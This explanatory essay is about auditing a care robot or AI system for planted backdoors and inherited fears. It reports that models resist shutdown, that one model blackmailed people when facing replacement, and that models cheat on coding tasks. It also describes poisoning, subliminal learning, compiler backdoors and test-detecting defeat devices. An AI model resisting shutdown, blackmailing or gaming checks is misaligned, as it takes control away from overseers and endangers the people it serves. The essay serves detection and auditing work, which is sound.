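# Checking a robot or AI system for hidden commands and inherited fears, and how sure its designer can be

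## What it means for a command or a fear to be built into a machine

The behaviour of robots and other AI systems comes partly from program code written by engineers and partly from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well on examples. A designer can therefore state exactly what a machine should value and still not know what it does value, since other people wrote much of the code and nobody wrote the trained part. For example, Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the character and values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, but warn at the start that the models' behaviour might not always match them.

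Suppose a home-care robot fetches medicine, helps its owner out of bed and returns to a charging dock at night. Its controller, which turns camera images and spoken requests into movements, is a trained model that the designer bought from another company and trained further on recordings of care work. The designer worries that somebody may have planted a phrase that makes the robot stop, perhaps halfway through lifting a person. The designer also worries that the robot may have picked up an aversion to being switched off, so that when its owner tells it to power down, it stalls by washing another cup or asking again whether the owner is sure.

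Laboratory work makes the planted phrase quite plausible. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained robot models, in simulation and on physical robots, to fail in a way an attacker chooses when given a harmless-sounding phrase, while leaving their normal work largely unaffected. But a sudden stop is only weak evidence that a phrase was planted, because Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FreezeVLA* that certain images can freeze robot models, making them ignore later instructions, even when nothing has been planted in them.

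### Code and weights

In ordinary code, a planted stop command might be a single line that cuts power to the motors if the microphone picks up the words "blue teapot". The line may be in an obscure file, and its author may have disguised it, but a programmer who finds it can work out what it does.

The robot's controller has no such line, because it is a neural network, which learns its tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output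 with the output its developers want and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A robot controller can have billions of weights. A disposition to stop at "blue teapot" could be spread across a great many of them, and the same weights would also be used in picking up cups.

Nobody can read a network's weights line by line, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from them by other means. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the inner workings of networks fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it has moved towards work with a more immediate use in safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand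 most single neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. That would help the designer a good deal, but it would not provide a list of rules, because knowing what most neurons respond to does not tell anyone what all of them will do together on a phrase nobody has tried.

### How the weights get their contents

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a large, varied collection of text, images or other material. Robot controllers often start from a model pretrained on pictures and human writing, so a robot used only to fold towels may retain patterns from novels and hospital memoirs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as the designer's recordings of care work. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, and a scoring system rewards the results its developers want and penalises those they do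 not.

Different companies may carry out different stages, as happened with the robot. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's existing knowledge and skills. The bought-in model was never neutral either, since pretraining already reflects the norms and gaps of its data. Filters sit outside the model, and an engineer can sometimes remove them without retraining. The censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 lies partly in the weights and partly in filters added when the model goes into service, so removing the filters leaves the part in the weights. The robot is divided in a similar way, with a network in the middle and ordinary software around it for the battery, the microphone and the emergency stop.

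### Open and concealed off switches

A command that stops the robot is not a fault in itself. A care robot should have a red stop button and a spoken stop command printed in its manual. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith publicly ask Claude not to undermine the people who have proper authority to tell it to stop.

A concealed switch may have exactly the same effect on the motors as a disclosed one, but they differ in who knows about them. A hidden directive is an instruction or goal built into a system without the knowledge of its designer or users, and its trigger is the input or situation that sets it off. A backdoor is a hidden directive that someone has planted on purpose to stay inactive until its trigger appears. Machines without neural networks can have backdoors too, and concealed shutdown code has been found in real equipment. Some directives have no single trigger. For example, a robot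 that quietly steered its owner towards one chain of pharmacies, in many kinds of conversation, would have a secret loyalty.

### A value, a habit or a fear

The designer's other worry, a built-in fear, needs more care because a robot could stall at power-down for different reasons. It may value something that switching off would prevent, such as finishing a load of laundry. It may have learned a habit from training recordings in which the robot always tidied up before docking. Or it may have a fear in the functional sense, meaning an internal state that makes a system avoid or resist something, whether or not the system feels anything.

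Psychologists distinguish purposeful action from habit by making a reward less valuable and checking whether the animal still works for it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The researchers then let them drink their fill for 45 minutes, one day of the flavour they had worked for and another day of a different flavour. After each session, they measured how often the mice pressed the lever, which no longer delivered the drink. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, so their pressing depended on how much they valued the drink. Mice acting out of habit would have pressed just as much on both days. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that purposeful action looks like habit if the experimenter has not really made the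 reward less valuable.

The designer can try something similar with the robot by taking away the laundry and seeing whether the stalling stops. If it continues, habit and fear are both still possible explanations, and the designer can try to tell them apart by varying the shutdown. A habit of tidying should look much the same before a five-minute pause and before a permanent shutdown. A fear of shutdown should grow with the threat and show up in other behavior once tidying is impossible.

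Calling this a fear need not imply that the machine feels anything. In everyday talk fear is a feeling, but researchers also use the word for defensive behaviour such as freezing, as *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* points out. Even in people, the two can occur separately. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* describes experiments in which threatening images, shown too briefly for participants to notice, set off bodily reactions and activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, although the participants reported no fear.

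Language models contain something that plays part of this role. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that go with 171 emotions. Researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion, then fed the stories back through it and recorded its activity. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as a user claimed to have taken a larger and more dangerous dose of a painkiller. The patterns came from pretraining, although later training shaped when they became active. The researchers also tested how the patterns affected behavior by strengthening them artificially. In test scenarios where an early version of the model faced replacement, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered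 it. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern also led to more cheating on programming tasks, in some cases while the model's written reasoning stayed composed. A calm tone of voice from the robot would therefore be weak evidence that no such pattern was influencing its behavior.

Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the claim of "functional emotions" with how emotions work in living things, and asks what it would take for a model's states to serve the same functions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. To show that the emotion belonged to the system, researchers would need to find structure that follows the system's own history of operation and does not simply reflect the emotion concepts in human text. This matters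 when inspecting a care robot, because a robot helping a frightened patient onto the stairs should register the patient's fear, and finding that pattern would not reveal a fault. Whether a model feels anything remains an open question, including for Anthropic's researchers. The designer can proceed without answering it, because a robot that resists its off switch is a hazard in either case.

### How something unintended gets in

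Someone can deliberately plant a hidden command in a model by training it on prepared examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this to make test models, whose known hidden behaviours let researchers try out detection methods. The training data was 90% ordinary examples and 10% prepared ones, and only about 5% of the whole contained the trigger. One model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, but not when the books merely come up. Another gives its planted slant only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A secret phrase is the simplest kind of trigger, so the designer cannot assume that a trigger will be a phrase.

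Training material can also pass on traits that no one intended. Human writing is full of people who dread death, and Askell and Carlsmith worry that Claude might carry over humanlike anxieties about its own continuity. They say that anything like emotion in Claude was not a deliberate design decision, and that Anthropic may have limited ability to prevent it. A system has an inherited aversion when training has unintentionally taught it to avoid something. The training material need not mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines how a model can sometimes pick up another model's quirk from number sequences that the other model generated.

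The rewards used in reinforcement learning can also produce an unintended trait. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that this training can introduce unexpected misbehaviour, including deception and exploiting flaws in the scoring. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example, in which the company's models came to fill their answers with goblins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When the company checked the reward meant to encourage that personality, it found that answers with goblins or gremlins scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. Outputs mentioning goblins or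 gremlins had also entered later training data, and a later model, GPT-5.5, was already in training before anyone found the cause.

A robot could learn to delay its own shutdown without anyone intending it, just as nobody at OpenAI wanted goblins. Suppose the company that sold the controller had trained it with a reward for each completed task. Every shutdown in the middle of a task would have reduced its reward, and delaying the shutdown would have increased it. The resulting aversion to shutdown would be inherited just as much as one learned from novels, and the designer who bought the finished model might see no sign of where it came from.

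### What it could mean to be sure

A robot's good behavior does not rule out a hidden command or an inherited fear. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the danger of models that are "right for the wrong reasons", behaving as their testers wish while pursuing some other aim. The designer therefore needs more than a record of good behavior, and must decide what kind of assurance to accept.

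The strictest kind is a proof, a chain of logic showing that a statement holds in every case it covers. Proofs suit ordinary code. The designer could prove, for instance, that whenever someone presses the red button, the stop program cuts power to the motors within a twentieth of a second, provided the hardware works as specified. Such proofs used to take so much labour that few projects attempted them, but language models are making them feasible at a much larger scale, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. A proof about the button doesn't rule out other problems, such as the robot keeping out of the owner's reach. The designer most wants to know whether any phrase would make the network stop, but nobody can currently give a general proof of that. Theorists have even proved that no practical inspection can find certain skilfully made backdoors.

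A statistical bound is a weaker kind of assurance about how often something happens. If the robot stalls at a proportion p of ordinary power-down commands, the chance of seeing no stall in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 trials without a stall the designer can say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. If 10,000 robots power down once a night, a rate just under that bound would still mean nearly ten stalls a night.

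The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and only if the robot behaves the same way in a test as it does at home. It is almost useless against a planted phrase, which a tester would have to guess but the person who planted it already knows. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word sequences, and a million random tries would cover one in a hundred trillion of them.

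The designer can still reach well-supported confidence about the planted phrase and about why a robot stalls. That confidence rests on several different checks, each of which could have exposed the problem and did not. The designer might examine the seller's records and the training data, try likely triggers, look at the network's internal activity and see how the robot responds to further training. Even a strong judgement based on these checks can be wrong. The value of a clean result depends on how often the same check finds a hidden behaviour in test models where researchers know there is one, so a check that nobody has tested this way should add very little to the designer's confidence.

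## Checking the ordinary code and hardware

The designer can begin with the parts of the robot that people wrote or built, which are the ordinary software around the network and the chips that run it. A planted stop command should be easiest to find here. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into an executable, a long string of numbers that a processor can carry out. The robot runs the executable, which is called firmware when it is stored in a device's own chips. A supplier may therefore, possibly without knowing it, show the designer clean source code while the chip holds something else.

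### How clean source code can give a compromised program

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes the best-known way for this to happen. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built the argument in three stages. He started with a student exercise in writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

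He then pointed out that compilers often translate their own source code. The C compiler, for example, is written in C. Suppose its programmers want it to understand a new symbol for a character whose code number is 11. They first have to write 11 in the compiler's source code, because the existing compiler does not know the symbol. After compiling and installing that version, they can replace the 11 with the symbol itself. The source code then no longer contains the number, but each compiler still builds it into the next.

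An attacker can pass on something worse in the same way. Thompson added a rule to the compiler that inserted a second password, known to him, whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the rule, so he added another that inserted both rules whenever the compiler translated a compiler. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete both rules from the source code. From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but every newly compiled copy of either was compromised.

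In the care robot, the target would be the stop program instead of the login program. Even if the designer read every line of its source code and recompiled it, the compiler would still insert the "blue teapot" command.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. He added that the same trick gets harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed bug in microcode, the instructions inside the processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". According to a set of notes called *Trusting Trust*, he had tried the compiler attack inside his organisation. His planted code contained a small mistake, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, and a colleague caught the attack because the mistake made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself.

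### Checking one compiler with another

There was no practical general answer for 25 years. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked one out in detail from a short suggestion Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It uses a second compiler with a separate history, which the attacker is unlikely to have tampered with.

Suppose the designer receives a compiler, A, along with its source code, S. The supplier says that compiling S with A produces A. The designer finds an unrelated compiler, T, which can be slow and basic as long as it can compile S. The designer compiles S with T to produce a new compiler, B. B's bytes will differ from A's because T chooses different machine instructions, but B should behave exactly as S specifies. The designer then compiles S with B to produce C. If A is also a faithful translation of S, A and B must give the same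 output for the same input, so C should match A in every bit.

The sizes below are invented, and the compromised version of A contains 400 bytes of planted code.

| Step | If A is honest | If A is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers A | 50,000 bytes | 50,400 bytes |
| A compiles S | 50,000 bytes, identical to A | 50,400 bytes, identical to A |
| T compiles S, producing B | 80,000 bytes | 80,000 bytes |
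| B compiles S, producing C | 50,000 bytes, identical to A | 50,000 bytes, different from A |

The second row is the obvious check, rebuilding the compiler with itself. A compromised compiler passes because the planted code copies itself into the new compiler. It fails the check in the last row because T never contained the planted code.

The method rests on several assumptions. T and the tools used for compiling and comparing must not contain anything that would affect the result, though T may have other faults or even be malicious in other ways. T must also handle the programming language as S uses it, and the compiler that S describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved formally that, under assumptions like these, a match means A corresponds to S. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC, and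 it detected the one small compiler that had been deliberately compromised.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, since it shows only that some assumption has failed. The cause might be an attack, or the supplier might have built A without anyone keeping a proper record of how. Wheeler found that poor records often prevent organisations from reproducing their own executables.

Separately written programs may be less independent than they look. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that different programmers working from the same specification tended to go wrong on the same inputs. Wheeler accepts that this matters for ordinary mistakes, but argues that a mistake is very unlikely to produce a self-copying attack, let alone the same one in two unrelated compilers. His argument seems right, but it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately compromises both compilers.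 The designer can make such an attack harder by repeating the test with several different choices of T, or with one that nobody outside the company has seen.

A match shows that S describes the program, so S is worth reading. But none of this shows that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read S and the source code of the stop program.

### The Newag trains

Code can often be hidden without a trick as clever as Thompson's, because customers rarely see the source code. Several Polish railways run Impuls passenger trains made by the company Newag. The trains kept breaking down after maintenance at independent workshops. According to RAILTARGET, two of them were standing in the workshop of a firm called SPS when a working train came to tow one away, and the working train also stopped as soon as the workers coupled it up. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains,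 although the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS, which was paying penalties for every day of delay, hired a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector.

The researchers copied the software out of the memory of the trains' controllers and decompiled it, translating the executable back into something closer to source code. They concluded that someone had written the locks deliberately. Woźniak (2024) explains in *Newag admits* that some trains locked when their satellite position fell inside certain areas, which covered independent repair yards. Standing still for more than 21 days could also trigger a lock. Train 31WE-015 locked by date, from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021.

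Ordinary testing would probably have missed that last lock. It was active on 21 days of the year, so an inspector who tested the train on one random day would have had about a 94% chance of missing it.

Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing settings stored in the controllers' memory. They left the software alone because changing it would have required new safety certification. No stored setting controlled the calendar lock on 31WE-015, so they did not fix that train.

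Newag denies putting the locks in. It told Woźniak that "in the source code we have such functionality does not exist", and it has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), which gives the company's side, blames the faults on unauthorised interference and says that hackers endangered passengers and infringed the company's copyright. But Woźniak reports that Newag's own lawsuit states that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, which makes it hard to blame the group for the locks. Dragon Sector also says, in a statement carried by Railway Technology, that all the trains still run the original software.

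Woźniak thinks Newag's admission has a legal reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, and Newag can argue that this ruling doesn't protect Dragon Sector if the group corrected nothing. Woźniak also points to the driver's display, which runs on a separate system and apparently showed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. If an outsider had added the lock, it would be quite a coincidence for both systems to use the same period.

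Newag sued SPS and the researchers for almost six million złoty, or about €1.4 million, and the case opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. The judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the time the trains were out of service. Olszewski (2025), a state secretary at Poland's digital ministry, told parliament in February 2025 that the national cybersecurity team had judged Dragon Sector's reports credible and that regional prosecutors in Kraków were handling the criminal case. The evidence that the locks existed is therefore strong, but who wrote them is still in dispute.

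Even if Newag's statement about its source code is true, it does not settle the question, because the trains run executables, which may not match that code. An independent expert would need to compile the source code and compare the result with the executables in the controllers.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's software responded to being tested, rather than to places and dates as the Newag locks did. Regulators measured a diesel car's exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The engine software recognised the schedule and kept emissions low until the test ended. On the road, it allowed higher emissions in return for better performance. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device.

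In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable equipment to two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit on laboratory rollers. The researchers found this discrepancy without seeing any code, but their measurements didn't reveal its cause. After further tests and questions from regulators, the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company on 18 September 2015, as The Morning Paper's *How they did it* (2017) recounts.

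Other people then looked for the mechanism. Daniel Lange and Felix Domke bought Volkswagen engine controllers on eBay, extracted the software and decompiled it, according to Boing Boing's *Dieselgate* (2015). A larger study, *How they did it* by Contag and colleagues, searched about 900 firmware images (complete copies of the software in a controller). The software compared the distance a car had covered over time with stored curves for the official tests. The researchers wrote a program to find such comparisons automatically.

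jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017) reports that the analysis worked on 924 images, of which 406 contained a defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one test curve switched on. Software released in December 2014 for the Passat also checked the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because cars aren't steered during tests on rollers. The researchers found a cruder method in the Fiat 500X, whose emission controls worked fully only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of many official tests.

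The gap between 406 and 333 matters for anyone inspecting a robot. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains that the engine controllers came from the supplier Bosch, and that carmakers switched on the cheating code by entering particular settings. Two cars could have the same program and behave differently because of a few stored numbers. Similarly, changing a stored value was enough to free most of the Newag trains. An inspector who compares only the programs could easily miss the difference.

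The automatic search was also built to find a known kind of defeat device, so a clean result would not have ruled out a new design. In *Volkswagen and Cheating Software*, Schneier (2015) argued for verifying software better and making more of it public. That would have helped here, but it would not have replaced the road tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the test detection by hand, whereas some trained AI systems detect tests without being programmed to.

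### A remote connection in a robot dog

The Go1, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, is more like the care robot. In March 2025 the security group AHA! published *CVE-2025-2894*, which reported that the Go1 contained an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right digital key could take complete control of the robot. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found the service already installed, and it started when the robot detected an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. The service also gave access to the robot's cameras.

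Security researchers call this a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in. Unlike a planted phrase, it lets an outsider send commands, which the robot obeys. It isn't clear that anyone meant harm, since companies use remote access for repairs. ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media* notes that the researchers' report leaves open whether the backdoor was deliberate or just bad design. The risk to an owner was much the same either way.

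Unitree took more than a year to withdraw a working key after a researcher publicly raised the problem in December 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. Withdrawing the key did not remove the service from robots already sold, and AHA! advised owners to remove it themselves.

### What the designer can do

The designer should first ask every supplier for source code and for a full record of how they built the executable. With both, an outside firm can attempt a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools give exactly the same bytes each time. If the outside firm's bytes match the supplier's, anyone who inserted something between the source code and the executable must have compromised both firms' tools. Both firms may well use the same compiler, so the compiler needs Wheeler's test as well. Doing all this for a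 whole robot is a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the stop program and whatever controls the motors.

The next step is to copy the firmware, including the stored settings, from a finished robot, preferably one bought through an ordinary shop, and compare it with the rebuilt version. If a supplier refuses to provide source code, specialists can decompile the firmware, as Dragon Sector did, but that is slower and easier to get wrong. They should look for code that reads the date, the robot's location or the time since it last moved, especially where the program has no obvious need for it, such as a location check in a program that only manages the battery. They should then find out how the robot uses that information.

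After that, the robot should run in real homes for months, with equipment recording its movements and power use separately from its own logs. The testers should leave it unused for a few weeks, have an independent workshop repair it, and run its clock through a whole year. They should also record every outside computer it contacts, which could reveal an undocumented service like the Go1's. The same robot should also go through the official safety tests so the designer can compare the two sets of measurements. A large difference would be a reason to re-examine the firmware, even if the robot passed every official test.

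The chips are harder to check, because a processor may carry out the firmware wrongly even if the firmware matches. Thompson's remark about microcode still applies. Running the same programs on processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results would make a planted fault harder to hide, but could still miss one triggered only by a rare input.

After these checks, the designer could be fairly confident about the stop button, the battery manager, the update system and the other programs around the network. The designer could be most confident about small programs that people can read in full, since no general method can work out what every possible program will do. The same comparison can show that the robot's weights are byte for byte the ones the seller supplied, but they would still match if the planted phrase was already in the seller's weights. The training material is the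 closest equivalent to source code for the weights.

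## Tracing what the training material passed on

The designer should ask the seller for all of the training material. Reading it could expose a crudely planted command, such as a batch of examples in which a robot freezes whenever somebody mentions a blue teapot. But the designer would learn much less from it than from source code. A compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer can usually work out from the source code what a program will do. Nobody has comparable rules for working out what a model will learn from its training material, and a model can learn something from a set of examples that no reader would find in any one of them.

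### A few hundred documents

The first difficulty is the amount of material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models by adding harmful documents to the training data. They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The bigger models therefore needed a smaller share of harmful data, not a fixed one.

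The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A hundred documents were generally too few. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and made up 0.00016% of the largest training run, which implies a run of about 260 billion tokens. If the planted documents were of average length, an inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1.6% chance of finding any of them. A computer can search the whole collection, but only for something the inspector has thought of.

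The backdoor in these experiments only made the model write gibberish, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns against assuming that 250 documents could install a complicated plan in a much larger model. This is less reassuring for a care robot than for a chatbot, because a controller that outputs nonsense when it hears a certain phrase could easily fail halfway through lifting someone.

### Subliminal learning

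A seller could remove every suspicious document and still pass on an unwanted trait. Companies often train one model, the student, on material written by another, the teacher, a method called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from material unrelated to that trait, which they named subliminal learning.

Their main experiment used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, or standing instruction, saying that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. They then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removed any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, which was 23–38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned the student on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction.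 When asked about its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than before. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and a teacher with harmful tendencies could pass those on too.

The change can be large or nearly absent. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiments in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and added new ones, including one in which the teacher wrote chess moves. Their results supported the original claims, but the effect's strength varied with the trait and the task, and one model showed almost no effect.

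Cloud and colleagues thought that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights for a trait to pass between them. Giving the teacher a preference slightly changes how it computes everything, including which numbers it tends to write. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by changing in a similar way, which also gives it the preference. A student with different starting weights would connect numbers and animals differently, so training on the same lists should change it in some unrelated way. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for small training steps, and their attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed.

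More recent work suggests that a shared starting point helps but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few of those students still changed a great deal, one by 61 points.

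The designer therefore needs to know which teacher model, if any, generated the robot's practice material. If the seller used an older version of the same controller, teacher and student would share a starting point, and the effect would be strongest. The designer also needs to know which models taught the teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed traits down chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Where a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

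### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for subliminal learning, and they lead to different advice for the designer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Leaving aside a scaling factor, a block of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids of numbers. The length of their shared narrow side, r, is called the rank, and a higher rank lets the addition learn more. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. Both transferred less well at higher and lower ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. At some ranks, the addition seems to imitate the teacher's numbers by adopting the preference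 associated with them, even though it could have learned the numbers alone.

The effect in those experiments was also fragile. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was trained and tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when it was tested without that prompt. If this explanation were complete, the designer could avoid the problem by training all the weights.

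In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love cats acted on the teacher much like a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. The student learned a similar vector from the numbers the teacher wrote. It picked up almost nothing when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, but it still picked up the preference when they replaced the instruction with the vector alone.

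This would explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the model never made it name the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals. It would also explain why a shared starting model helps, since different models represent the same idea with different patterns of activity. But the explanation is incomplete, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. Cancelling the student's learned vector removed over half of the preference in their main test, but not all of it.

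Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general mechanism that doesn't need a teacher to write the data. They build on evidence that the logarithms of a model's output probabilities follow a roughly linear pattern, so small influences from many examples can add up. Each example might fit a hidden instruction better than an alternative would, but by too little for a reader to notice. Thousands of such examples together could teach the model to behave as if it had received the instruction. The researchers produced these effects just by choosing which examples to keep from an ordinary dataset, and the effects carried over to unrelated models.

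The LoRA explanation seems too narrow. Tang and colleagues passed on preferences while training all of a model's weights, without the kind of training algorithm Blank and colleagues had considered necessary. Their model had only 160 million weights, so the earlier negative results may still hold for the larger models used in those experiments.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile much of this. The researchers recovered the teacher's preference from number lists even when training on those lists had barely changed the student. When they added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, students that had seemed unaffected began to pick up the preference. The signal may therefore be present in the data whether or not a particular training method brings it out. If so, the designer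 can't rely on a seller's report that the data had no ill effects, because the designer's own fine-tuning might bring out something the seller's did not.

### Ordinary data with unexpected effects

Training data can have surprising effects even when nobody has built a teacher model with a secret preference. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, examines how common such data might be. It covers eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, treating drink-driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

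Automated searches then looked for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that resembled ordinary training material but would produce one of these behaviours in a small language model trained on them. The searches found 9,119 candidates. A stronger model that had played no part in the search judged the trained models' answers again. The researchers kept the 6,575 datasets (72%) that still raised the behaviour above its usual rate.

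One of these datasets begins with advice on leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain carrying the one when adding numbers. When a user who had the car asked the model trained on it to plan a Saturday night for a group of friends, it suggested a rooftop bar and a makeshift bar on the back seat. The search used a small model, but 72% of the datasets also produced their intended behaviour in all five other models that the researchers tried.

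To test whether people could have predicted this, the researchers recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and chose 64 datasets. Each participant read nine datasets, one of them an easy attention check, and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Four people failed the check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so a guess counted as correct if it named any of them, and random guessing would have been right half the time. The participants were right in 63% of trials, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 86%.

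The model did outperform the human participants, but the 86% score overstates how well it did. On the stricter question of which behaviour each dataset was designed to produce, it scored 57%, compared with 21% for the human participants and 12.5% for chance. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which often counted as correct under the looser scoring because 43 of the 64 datasets (67%) raised shutdown resistance. Giving that answer every time, without reading any data, would have scored at least 67%, slightly better than the human experts.

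Only eight of the 64 datasets were designed to cause shutdown resistance, but many others caused it too. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning may have made the model more willing to answer. Before fine-tuning, it often responded to questions about being shut down with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, neither of which counts as resistance. Afterwards, it was more likely to discuss the question, and some of what it wrote sounded like an argument for staying on. If this explanation is right, the increase in resistance doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning created a new aversion to being shut down.

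They believe this but did not test it directly, and a later version of their collection gives some reason to doubt it. For that version, they rewrote the shutdown questions and required a dataset to have a clearly larger effect than random samples of ordinary training data. Of the retested datasets that kept their intended effect, 71% still raised shutdown resistance under this stricter rule. Fine-tuning on just any ordinary data therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the rise, although greater willingness to answer could still be part of it. A rise in the robot's shutdown resistance after fine-tuning is worth investigating, but the designer should compare its answers from before and after training before calling the change a fear.

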